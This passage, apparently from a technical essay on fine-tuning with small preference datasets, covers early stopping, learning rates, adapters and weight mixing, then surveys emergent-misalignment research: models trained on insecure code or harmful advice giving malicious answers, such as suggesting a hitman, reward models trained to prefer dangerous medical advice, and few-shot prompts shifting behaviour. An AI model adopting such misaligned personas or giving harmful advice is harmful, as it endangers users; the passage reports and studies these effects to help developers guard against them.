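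The number of steps therefore sets the balance between fit and spread. Maclaurin and colleagues measure that balance with the variational lower bound, which adds the distribution's entropy to its average log-probability under the model and the data. The best time to stop is when the bound peaks. On the quadratic, each step multiplies both the spread and the distance by 1 − ηh. After 100 steps, 37% of the original spread remains in the direction with h = 1 and 99% in the direction with h = 0.01.

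In a test on house prices, the bound peaked at about the same training step as held-out accuracy, although it used only training data. It was worse at choosing network size, selecting 30 hidden units when 300 gave the best test results. Maclaurin and colleagues concede that a validation set is still more practical. Fine-tuning adds a difficulty because it starts from one known set of weights, so there is no initial spread for training to reduce.

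### What Adam and a single epoch change

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Without noise, every weight would move by about η per step, however shallow the slope. If the optimum were at a distance of 1 in every direction, 100 steps of 0.01 would cover nearly all of that distance whether the curvature h was 1 or 0.01. Plain gradient descent covered 63% and 1% respectively, so with Adam, early stopping would no longer filter out movement in the low-curvature directions.

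Real gradients are noisy, and where noise dominates, opposing steps partly cancel. Adam therefore still limits movement along some of the directions that few examples affect, but λ = 1/(ηt) no longer describes by how much.

The argument fails for a different reason when training lasts a single epoch, or one pass through the data. The theorem assumes that every gradient descent step uses the same loss, but in a single epoch each example affects only one step, so a developer who stops halfway has ignored half the comparisons. The curvature of a large network also changes as its weights move. For these reasons, ηt is only a rough guide to how strongly early stopping and a small step size restrain a language model.

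### Epochs, batches and the size of the dataset

Even so, the formula explains how the usual training settings combine. A run of E epochs on n examples in batches of size B takes E × n/B steps, so the matching prior has precision

λ = B / (η × E × n)

A learning rate of 0.2 is far too high for a language model, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. At that rate, with batches of 20, one epoch on 500 pairs takes 25 steps and gives a λ of 0.2, while one epoch on 5,000 pairs takes 250 steps and gives a λ of 0.02. A fixed number of epochs therefore gives the smaller dataset a prior ten times as strong, relative to the average loss.

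The two priors are worth the same number of comparisons, though, because the total precision, λ × n, is 100 in both cases. A comparison between evenly matched answers adds 0.25 when they differ by one unit, so the prior is worth 400 comparisons. It allows 500/900, or 56%, of the full movement with 500 pairs, and 5,000/5,400, or 93%, with 5,000. The prior matters less as the data grow, as it should. But if the developer fixes the number of steps at 25, λ stays at 0.2 and the prior is worth 4,000 comparisons with the larger dataset. The restraint then grows with the data, as it does under a fixed β.

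The number of epochs can matter a lot under Adam too. With batches of 32, one epoch is 16 steps for 500 pairs and 1,875 steps for the 60,000 pairs in a dataset like UltraFeedback. A developer who copies a one-epoch recipe from a large project and uses it on 500 pairs will barely move the model.

Training for more epochs would move the model further, at the risk of fitting mistaken labels. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of updates, repeating fewer examples gave better results than using more examples once. But those examples were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and repetition may help less with verdicts as noisy as those in the tone dataset.

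### Does adapter rank matter?

Many developers train only a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The adapter's rank is the width of those thin matrices. A low rank looks like a strong prior because it rules out most possible changes to the weights.

A low LoRA rank probably doesn't restrain training on a small preference dataset, because even a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity to fit it. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512. With the standard scaling, the learning curve at the start of training was almost identical for every rank, and low ranks fell behind only once the adapter ran out of capacity. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, while 500 verdicts contain at most 500 bits of information. The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning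 and reinforcement learning, so applying them to DPO is an extrapolation.

The learning rate matters much more. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best one for training all the weights, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps, though they call the evidence for the higher figure anecdotal. One of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so changes to the other have little effect until the first has grown. A developer who switches to an adapter and keeps the old learning rate therefore unintentionally restrains the model much more.

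### When training stops before β matters

The KL coefficient β determines where DPO would end up with unlimited training. Whether a real run gets there depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and β.

Suppose raters compare the same two answers many times, 70% prefer the warm one, and the reference model gives each answer equally often. Let g² measure how strongly a gradient step changes Δ, the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the answers. If g² stays constant, an approximation that Kruzhilov also uses, the DPO loss starts with a curvature of β²g²/4 in the direction that changes Δ. By the formula for the quadratic, the distance covered then depends on

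β² × g² × ηt / 4

If this number is far below 1, the run ends well short of the policy that β implies, so early stopping limits how far the model moves, whereas β sets the limit if the number is far above 1. The table uses an illustrative value of 100 for g² × ηt.

| β | Warm share with unlimited training | Warm share when the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 85% |
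| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 55% |

At β = 0.5 the run reaches the optimum. At the typical value of 0.1 it stops far short of it, and at 0.01 the model moves even less, because a lower β also makes the early steps smaller.

This reversal of β's usual effect also appears in Kruzhilov's experiments with plain gradient descent. A run with β = 0.002 had a higher KL divergence than one with β = 0.01 only after the third epoch, so a developer who had stopped earlier would have concluded that the lower β was more cautious.

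Reinforcement learning with a reward model doesn't have this quirk, because its β weights a separate penalty. Gao and colleagues found that increasing this penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

### What recent studies of forgetting measured

A model that moves too far can lose abilities it had before training, which researchers call forgetting. Most recent measurements of forgetting come from supervised fine-tuning, and they suggest that the learning rate has an effect beyond its contribution to the product ηt.

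Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained four models of about a billion parameters to imitate responses in the Anthropic HH dataset. At the same training loss, the models trained with higher learning rates had lost more general ability. Their explanation is that a larger step changes the model's internal representations in proportion to its size, but improves the loss less than proportionally. Most of the difference appeared early, and a run on 500 pairs may consist entirely of early steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) supports this with a bound on the forgetting in each step. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss, and is usually largest at the start of training.

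Learning rate and batch size can have a large effect on how much a model forgets. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. The settings with the best score on the new task beat a gentler combination of learning rate and batch size by 1 point, but left the model 9 points worse on a set of earlier abilities. Forgetting began so early that training for fewer epochs wouldn't have prevented it. At a low learning rate, training for three epochs instead of two didn't fully match the gains from a higher rate.

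No learning rate is safe for every model and task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that sensitivity to the learning rate depends on both the model and the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that lowering the rate under a standard schedule gave uncompetitive results on the new task, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Joshi and colleagues.

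The distance the weights travel is a poor predictor of forgetting, which is a problem for any prior defined on weights. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of this distance, along with the training loss, and none separated the runs that forgot badly from the rest. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested similar measures on a small image-recognition network, where they explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the new task, explained 96% in that network and 71% in language models. This is the direction of KL that works like a Dirichlet prior.

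Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty. They attribute this to training on the model's own responses, which favours solutions near the starting point. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad responses, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so learning from such contrasts doesn't seem to protect a model by itself. Joshi and colleagues dispute the wider conclusion, because supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting on two of their three tasks once they chose training settings based on what the model retained as well as what it gained.

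There is less direct evidence on DPO, but it is somewhat reassuring. In *CapTrack* (2026), models largely kept their knowledge under DPO, whereas under supervised fine-tuning on instructions, Llama models lost 4.3% and Gemma models lost 11.3%.

### Mixing the old and new weights

A developer who has already trained the model can still pull it back towards the reference. Weight interpolation takes an average of each old and new weight:

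θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new

An α of 0 gives the reference model and an α of 1 gives the trained one. Trying another value needs no further training, so after one run the developer can test many settings for how strongly to hold the model near the reference.

On the quadratic, interpolation restrains the model differently from early stopping. If training has reached the optimum, α = 0.5 moves the model half the distance in every direction, whatever the curvature, so it doesn't filter out directions that few examples bear on. The equivalent prior has a precision of h × (1 − α)/α. The developer would get the same prior by adding n × (1 − α)/α imaginary examples that use the same prompts and confirm the old model's answers. With 500 real examples, a prior worth 400 imaginary ones corresponds to α = 500/900, or 0.56. This equivalence is exact only for a linear model with squared error.

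Interpolation works in large networks partly because the old and new weights often lie in the same low-loss region. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) found that image models stayed accurate all along the straight line between the two. In a single training run reported in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), interpolating with α = 0.5 raised a model's score on a held-out test from 71.6 to 82.3 and barely changed its score on the target task, from 91.1 to 91.5.

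*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) provides the most relevant evidence for preference training. Of the methods it compared on a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging the weights from before and after reinforcement learning gave the best trade-off between alignment and forgetting. Restraining the model during training may do about as well. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compared the two approaches at equal forgetting on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found differences of at most 0.023 nats, too small to distinguish from chance with three runs.

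Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights can fail if training moves the weights out of the loss valley where they started. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests this is why halfway mixtures, usually close to the best choice, worked less well with its own fine-tuning method.

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by mixing the outputs of the reference model and a DPO-trained model at each token, though this requires running both. When applied to whole responses, this kind of mixing multiplies the log-probability gap Δ by α, so α = 0.5 has the same effect on a fully trained DPO model as doubling β. Mixing also works on a run that stopped early. In the example with β = 0.1, mixing with α = 0.5 would lower the share of warm answers from 85% to 71%.

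## How few examples have shifted broad behaviour

A developer who wants to restrain an update also needs to know how far a small dataset can move a model on prompts unlike the training data. Most measurements of this come from research on emergent misalignment, because harmful answers to innocent questions are easy to count. Nearly all of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs.

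### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no mention of it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. More surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In one answer, it suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

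Two control experiments show that training on code doesn't cause this misalignment by itself. Models trained on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code paired with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Because only the requests changed in the second control, Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind a response matters as well as its content.

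The same amount of training data has very different effects on different models. Misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1 but were nearly absent in weaker models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models.

The conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, report that the effect grew with the size of the dataset but did not increase with training for several epochs. The second finding is odd given the early-stopping formula, under which 12 passes over 500 examples restrain a model exactly as much as one pass over 6,000. If the effect depended only on how far training moved the model, repeating examples should have worked as well as adding new ones. So either the number of different examples matters in its own right, or the first pass had already produced most of the effect.

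The number of examples is a crude measure of how far a dataset will shift behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed 20% of the harmful examples from a training set and retrained the model. Depending on which examples were removed, the misalignment rate fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tracked how well the model had learned the training task and found that, in most of its runs, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell.

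### Diluting the bad examples

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500), and the effect was still mild.

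These figures don't give the smallest number of bad examples that can cause harm, because Wang and colleagues replaced each bad example they removed with a good one. Training on 1,500 wrong answers alone might do more damage than training on them mixed with 4,500 correct ones. Wang and colleagues also say that their thresholds are not a lower bound.

Changes inside the model appeared with a much smaller share of bad examples. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, and found one that they link to a toxic persona. This feature became more active when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad. At that point the model still scored 0% on their test of misaligned answers, so the test alone would have missed the change.

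Reversing the effect took very little data. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure code examples and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. That comes to 140 examples, though they give 120 in the text and 200 in the summary table. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

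The original dataset happened to contain 6,000 examples, and nobody had looked for the smallest one that would work, so the results don't show that harm takes 6,000 examples and repair takes 140. The headline figures also overstate the repair. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one they repaired with secure code. Still, the result fits Ji and colleagues' finding that later training is easier to undo than earlier training.

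Another of the OpenAI experiments is closer to preference training. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. A second language model graded its answers and gave high rewards to insecure code or to inaccurate advice on health, law or cars. o3-mini became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions, even though training gave it only one number for each answer it wrote and no examples of bad answers to copy.

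An automatic grader can score every response the training run produces, so the o3-mini result doesn't show what a few hundred human labels would do. The model also became less coherent later in training, so Wang and colleagues reported the last checkpoint that was incoherent less than 5% of the time. The effect was much stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

### Eight examples in a prompt

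Examples can also change a model's behaviour without training. When a user puts them in the prompt, the model follows their pattern for the rest of the conversation, which is called in-context learning. Betley and colleagues tried to produce emergent misalignment this way but, according to their slides, failed. Afonin and colleagues (2026) succeeded, and reported misaligned answers with as few as two examples.

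The choice of examples may explain the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier version of Afonin's study, in which medical and security examples produced misalignment rates of 2% to 17% and insecure code produced no misalignment. If Betley and colleagues used their usual insecure code, the two results agree.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that how the examples are presented also matters a great deal. They put eight pieces of bad advice about either money or extreme sports in the prompt, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 broad questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the misalignment rate stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents. When the same words appeared as an assistant's answers, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for money and 32 points higher for sports.

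The gap hardly shrank when Liu and colleagues dropped every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. They tried ten sets of eight examples for each topic, and the gap appeared with every set, but it ranged from 11 to 44 points. With so few examples, its size depends heavily on which ones are in the set.

Liu and colleagues also raised the model's misalignment rate from 0% to 68% by explicitly asking it to continue the style and attitude of the financial documents. The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of only 11 points for financial advice, and several other leading models showed no gap.

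These experiments don't change any weights, so the effect ends with the conversation and doesn't depend on the KL coefficient, the number of training steps or the learning rate. They do show that a handful of examples can broadly shift some models' behaviour before any training begins.

### One thousand preference pairs

Puri and Prakash (2026) provide the most direct evidence on preference data in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They generated 1,000 prompts asking for medical advice and 1,000 asking for financial advice, each with one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer of similar length. They labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure. The harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the sound one says the child needs to see a doctor that day.

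Puri and Prakash first trained two strong reward models on these pairs for one epoch. Before training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher on 799 new pairs covering eight fields. After training on medical pairs, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from the other seven fields, such as law and home repairs. Training on financial pairs raised the figure to 97%.

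The dataset was half the threshold Gao and colleagues found with much weaker models. Its labels were perfectly consistent, which human labels never are, but the result shows that 1,000 pairs can be plenty.

Training on fewer pairs had a much smaller effect. After ten training steps, or 160 pairs, the same reward model scored the harmful answer higher in only 8% of pairs with medical training and 3% with financial training. But the sound answer's average lead had already fallen from 37 points to between 8 and 9. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would have missed most of that change.

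RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The fully trained versions lost only about 5 points overall, though they lost 7 to 11 on its safety questions, where they still usually preferred the safe answer. On pairs written for Betley's eight questions, they preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. The training's effect spread to plausible bad advice in almost every field, and less to harm in general.

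The control experiment is more relevant to the developer with 500 comparisons about tone. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as preferred. This raised the model's preference for harmful answers from 0% to 9.5% across the eight fields, and to 22% on medical questions. The sound answer's average lead fell from 37 points to 3. The preference for harmful answers stayed near zero on the pairs written for Betley's questions.

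One likely reason is that the politer answers were also vaguer. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the less polite answer named caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes, while the polite answer mentioned neither. The harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring, so a reward model that had learned to favour gentle, vague replies would sometimes choose them. A tone dataset could easily have the same flaw.

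Puri and Prakash also used the harmful pairs to train the ordinary language models that the reward models came from. They trained one version using DPO on the full pairs, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and another using supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers alone. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer on the 799 new pairs, meaning that a reward model gave it a higher score or a language model gave it a higher average log-probability per token.

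| Model | Before training | After financial pairs | After medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 97.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama with DPO | 24.8% | 71.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama with supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 95.7% | 91.5% |
| Qwen with DPO | 22.5% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen with supervised fine-tuning | 22.5% | 47.4% | 46.3% |

When Puri and Prakash asked Betley's eight questions, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning wrote misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. The models trained with DPO wrote none in 800 answers. If those answers are independent, the DPO models' true rate on these questions is very probably below 0.4%.

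This doesn't prove that DPO is safe. The Llama model's probabilities had shifted a long way towards harmful answers, even though it didn't produce any on the test. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and only 1,000 pairs, the run may have stopped well before DPO had its full effect. Puri and Prakash ran almost all their settings only once, with this same amount of training, so we don't know whether 5,000 pairs or several epochs would have changed the answers too. They also didn't test whether a policy trained against a corrupted reward model picks up its preferences.

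*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) also used DPO pairs, to try to prevent emergent misalignment while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. The pairs steered the model away from any of its own answers that a frozen copy of it judged unethical. Its average alignment score ended at 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without the DPO pairs. The judge that assigned these scores sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers that a person would find harmless, so a 6-point difference means little.

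### Harmless and helpful changes

Small datasets had improved broad behaviour long before anyone described emergent misalignment. PALMS (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 short texts that reflected a chosen set of values, and human raters found its answers closer to those values. LIMA (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning on models with little or no training as assistants, so the models had a lot of room to improve.

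A broad change can also be neither good nor bad. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce specific failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Training on about 2,400 examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on ten such failures. Chen and colleagues estimate that aligning published open models took 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

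The comparison favours the small dataset, because the training targeted the same ten failures that the evaluation measured, while a released model's alignment has to cover far more. The agents could also choose their own training methods, so the 2,400 examples were not necessarily preference pairs. The result is evidence that a small dataset can fix known problems efficiently, but weaker evidence that the benefits spread to other behaviour. In related experiments on smaller models, optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

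Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested more directly whether good behaviour spreads. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities. According to that update, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

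Harmful datasets may seem to change behaviour more broadly than good ones partly because of how researchers measure the change. An assistant that already answers innocent questions well can get much worse on them but hardly any better, so a harmful dataset has far more room to show an effect. A surprising broad shift also makes a more interesting paper than a dataset that taught only what its makers intended, so developers shouldn't assume that broad shifts are the usual outcome of training on a few thousand examples.

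### How much depends on the measurement

The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out. Both rates are far above zero, but a developer can use only the second to estimate roughly what to expect on questions that weren't chosen for their results.

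Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had each model complete every sentence three times. They also changed the measure of emergent misalignment to the result for insecure code minus the result for secure code, because training on secure code can make a model slightly worse too. GPT-4o still showed a clear effect by this measure.

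The format of a question can matter as much as its content. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked the model to format its reply as Python code, which resembles the training data. When they trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences full of figures with bad associations, such as 666, the effect was strongest on test questions with the same structure as the training prompts. Their slides show an even larger difference for a model without assistant training. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but only 6% when it labelled them "User_1" and "User_2". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, also alters the effect.

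Most studies have a language model judge the answers. They usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored a single set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition than Betley and colleagues did, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

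Judges don't always overestimate misalignment, though. In a blind check by Liu and colleagues, people rated 31% of one set of answers as misaligned, compared with the judge's 28%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether misalignment requires harmful data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular opinions about art and design, and then on toilet-related answers. Judges classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent responses as misaligned. Odd data of any kind may make a model behave worse, or the judges may mistake odd answers for harmful ones. Either way, a rate of about 5% after training on harmful data isn't good evidence that the harm in the data caused it.

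Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, leaving out any test item from the same field as the training data. The control models barely changed, so the shifts in the other models came from the bad answers rather than from the prompts or fine-tuning in general.

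If r is the rate of a given behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards, Domingues and colleagues define the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The formula magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. A rise from 60% to 77% gives a shift of 0.43, while the same 17-point rise from zero gives 0.17. This affects the results for deception, which most of the models showed about half the time or more before any training.

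Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect damage to its abilities. A model that gets worse at answering questions will give more false answers, which a judge can mistake for dishonesty. Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of general ability, but Gemma-3-4B lost almost 6 and shifted by only 0.217 on average, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation. Ministral's rate of coherent answers also fell by 23 points. Filtering out the incoherent answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because those that remain may not be typical.

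Domingues and colleagues also ran Betley's eight questions on all their models. The rates tracked the average shift, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were little help in identifying which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

The eight models trained on the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, even though the dataset shifted discrimination by 0.18. The models that Puri and Prakash trained with DPO also scored zero on those questions, so they too may have changed in ways the questions don't measure.

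## Why a few examples can be enough

The 6,000 coding examples that made GPT-4o misaligned don't mention crime or ruling the world, so the model can't have copied its answers on those subjects from them. One explanation is that training examples act as evidence about which character is speaking. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, so bringing out one of these characters should take far less data than teaching it a new one.

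### What sort of person would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of this idea. To predict text by many different people, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants, so it learns a large stock of personas in pretraining. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a response to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way to that prompt.

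The prediction works because people's traits tend to go together. Someone who slips security flaws into code without mentioning them is more likely than most programmers to wish others harm. Someone who uses nineteenth-century names for birds is more likely to think that the United States has 38 states, and a model trained on old bird names gave that number. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that emergent misalignment looks like a change of disposition, because the bad behaviour is coherent and persistent rather than a set of scattered errors.

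What a model learns from an example depends as much on the prompt as on the response. Writing insecure code for someone who asked for it, perhaps to teach a class, does not suggest malice. This would explain why Betley and colleagues' models stayed aligned when the users in the training data asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting deliberately adds such requests to the training data.

Plain statements can serve as evidence too. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of it doing so.

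In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works like Bayesian conditioning. Training on a response makes a hypothesis about the author more probable if it predicted that response and less probable if it predicted something else. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong. In one test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless maths task if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its underlying pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal chances. Later training had therefore changed what the model wrote for the user as well as the Assistant's replies.

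### Fourteen examples

Suppose that before training the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as an honest one to write each training response. By Bayes' rule, every example doubles the odds of malice. After 10 examples they are 1,024 to 10,000, a probability of 9%. Malice first becomes the more likely explanation after 14 examples, when the odds are 16,384 to 10,000. After 20 examples its probability is 99%.

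If both characters are equally likely to write each response, the ratio is 1, and even a million examples don't change the odds. If the starting odds are 10,000 to 1, a ratio of 1.1 reverses them at the 97th example and a ratio of 2 at the 14th. With a ratio of 2, raising the starting odds to a million to 1 delays the reversal only to the 20th example.

A beta prior with the same mean can behave very differently from a prior over two characters. Beta(1, 9999) also starts at 1 in 10,000, but 14 bad examples in a row raise its estimate only to 15/10,014, or 0.15%. It spreads probability over every possible rate of bad behaviour, so a run of bad examples mostly shifts it towards slightly higher rates. The two-character prior has no rates in between, so the evidence multiplies until one character is almost certain.

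Good examples pull the other way. Let each bad example multiply the odds of malice by b and each good one divide them by g. If a share s of the examples is bad, the average change in the log odds per example is

s × ln b − (1 − s) × ln g

Malice becomes more likely only when s is above ln g / (ln b + ln g). With b and g both equal to 2, the threshold is 50%. If b stays at 2, the threshold falls to 25% when g is 1.26 and rises to 75% when g is 8. Wang and colleagues' health and code datasets caused misalignment at those two shares, respectively. On this reading, a bad health answer carries three times as much evidence as a good one, and a piece of insecure code carries a third as much as a secure one. The lower weight for insecure code is plausible because honest programmers also write it by accident.

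But the calculation predicts a far sharper change than anyone has observed. With 6,000 examples and b and g equal to 2, going from 49% bad to 51% bad would multiply the final odds by 2²⁴⁰. In practice, even when every example was bad, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 20% of Betley and colleagues' selected questions.

The result is more realistic with a third character, a programmer who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent. The coding examples fit this programmer and the villain equally well, so training rules out the honest, careful assistant but leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. If the bad programmer was four times as likely as the villain before training, the villain's probability ends up at 20%, however many coding examples follow. Only examples of bad behaviour on other subjects would raise it.

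A set of 500 comparisons about tone does little to distinguish a kind doctor from a flatterer, so the model's prior largely determines which of the two it comes to resemble.

### Evidence that grows more slowly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian formula of this kind to the behaviour of real models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for their main tests and five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Each example asked whether a certain statement was something the assistant would say, and gave the answer that fitted the persona. After up to 128 such examples in the prompt, they measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way. Their formula is

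log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the evidence in the first example, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The term a × m is the effect of steering, which adds a multiple m of some direction to the model's internal activations. Steering has the same effect as changing the prior, because it shifts the log odds by a fixed amount whatever the examples are. When the log odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, hardly moving at first, then rising quickly and levelling off.

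The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. That is impressive for four fitted numbers, but it shows that the model's behaviour follows this curve, not that the network carries out Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, which are smoother than the responses to any single prompt.

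All these examples were in prompts, and no weights changed. In fine-tuning, the evidence in each example would also depend on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so the fitted values of γ and α don't carry over. But evidence may still add up more slowly than the simple calculation assumes.

If α is 0.5, for instance, evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. Odds of 1 to 10,000 must double 13.3 times before the two characters are equally likely, so the reversal now takes 13.3², or about 177, examples. The table gives the probability of malice for these starting odds when the first example doubles them.

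| Examples | Every example doubles the odds | Evidence grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 14 | 62% | 0.13% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9% |
| 177 | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

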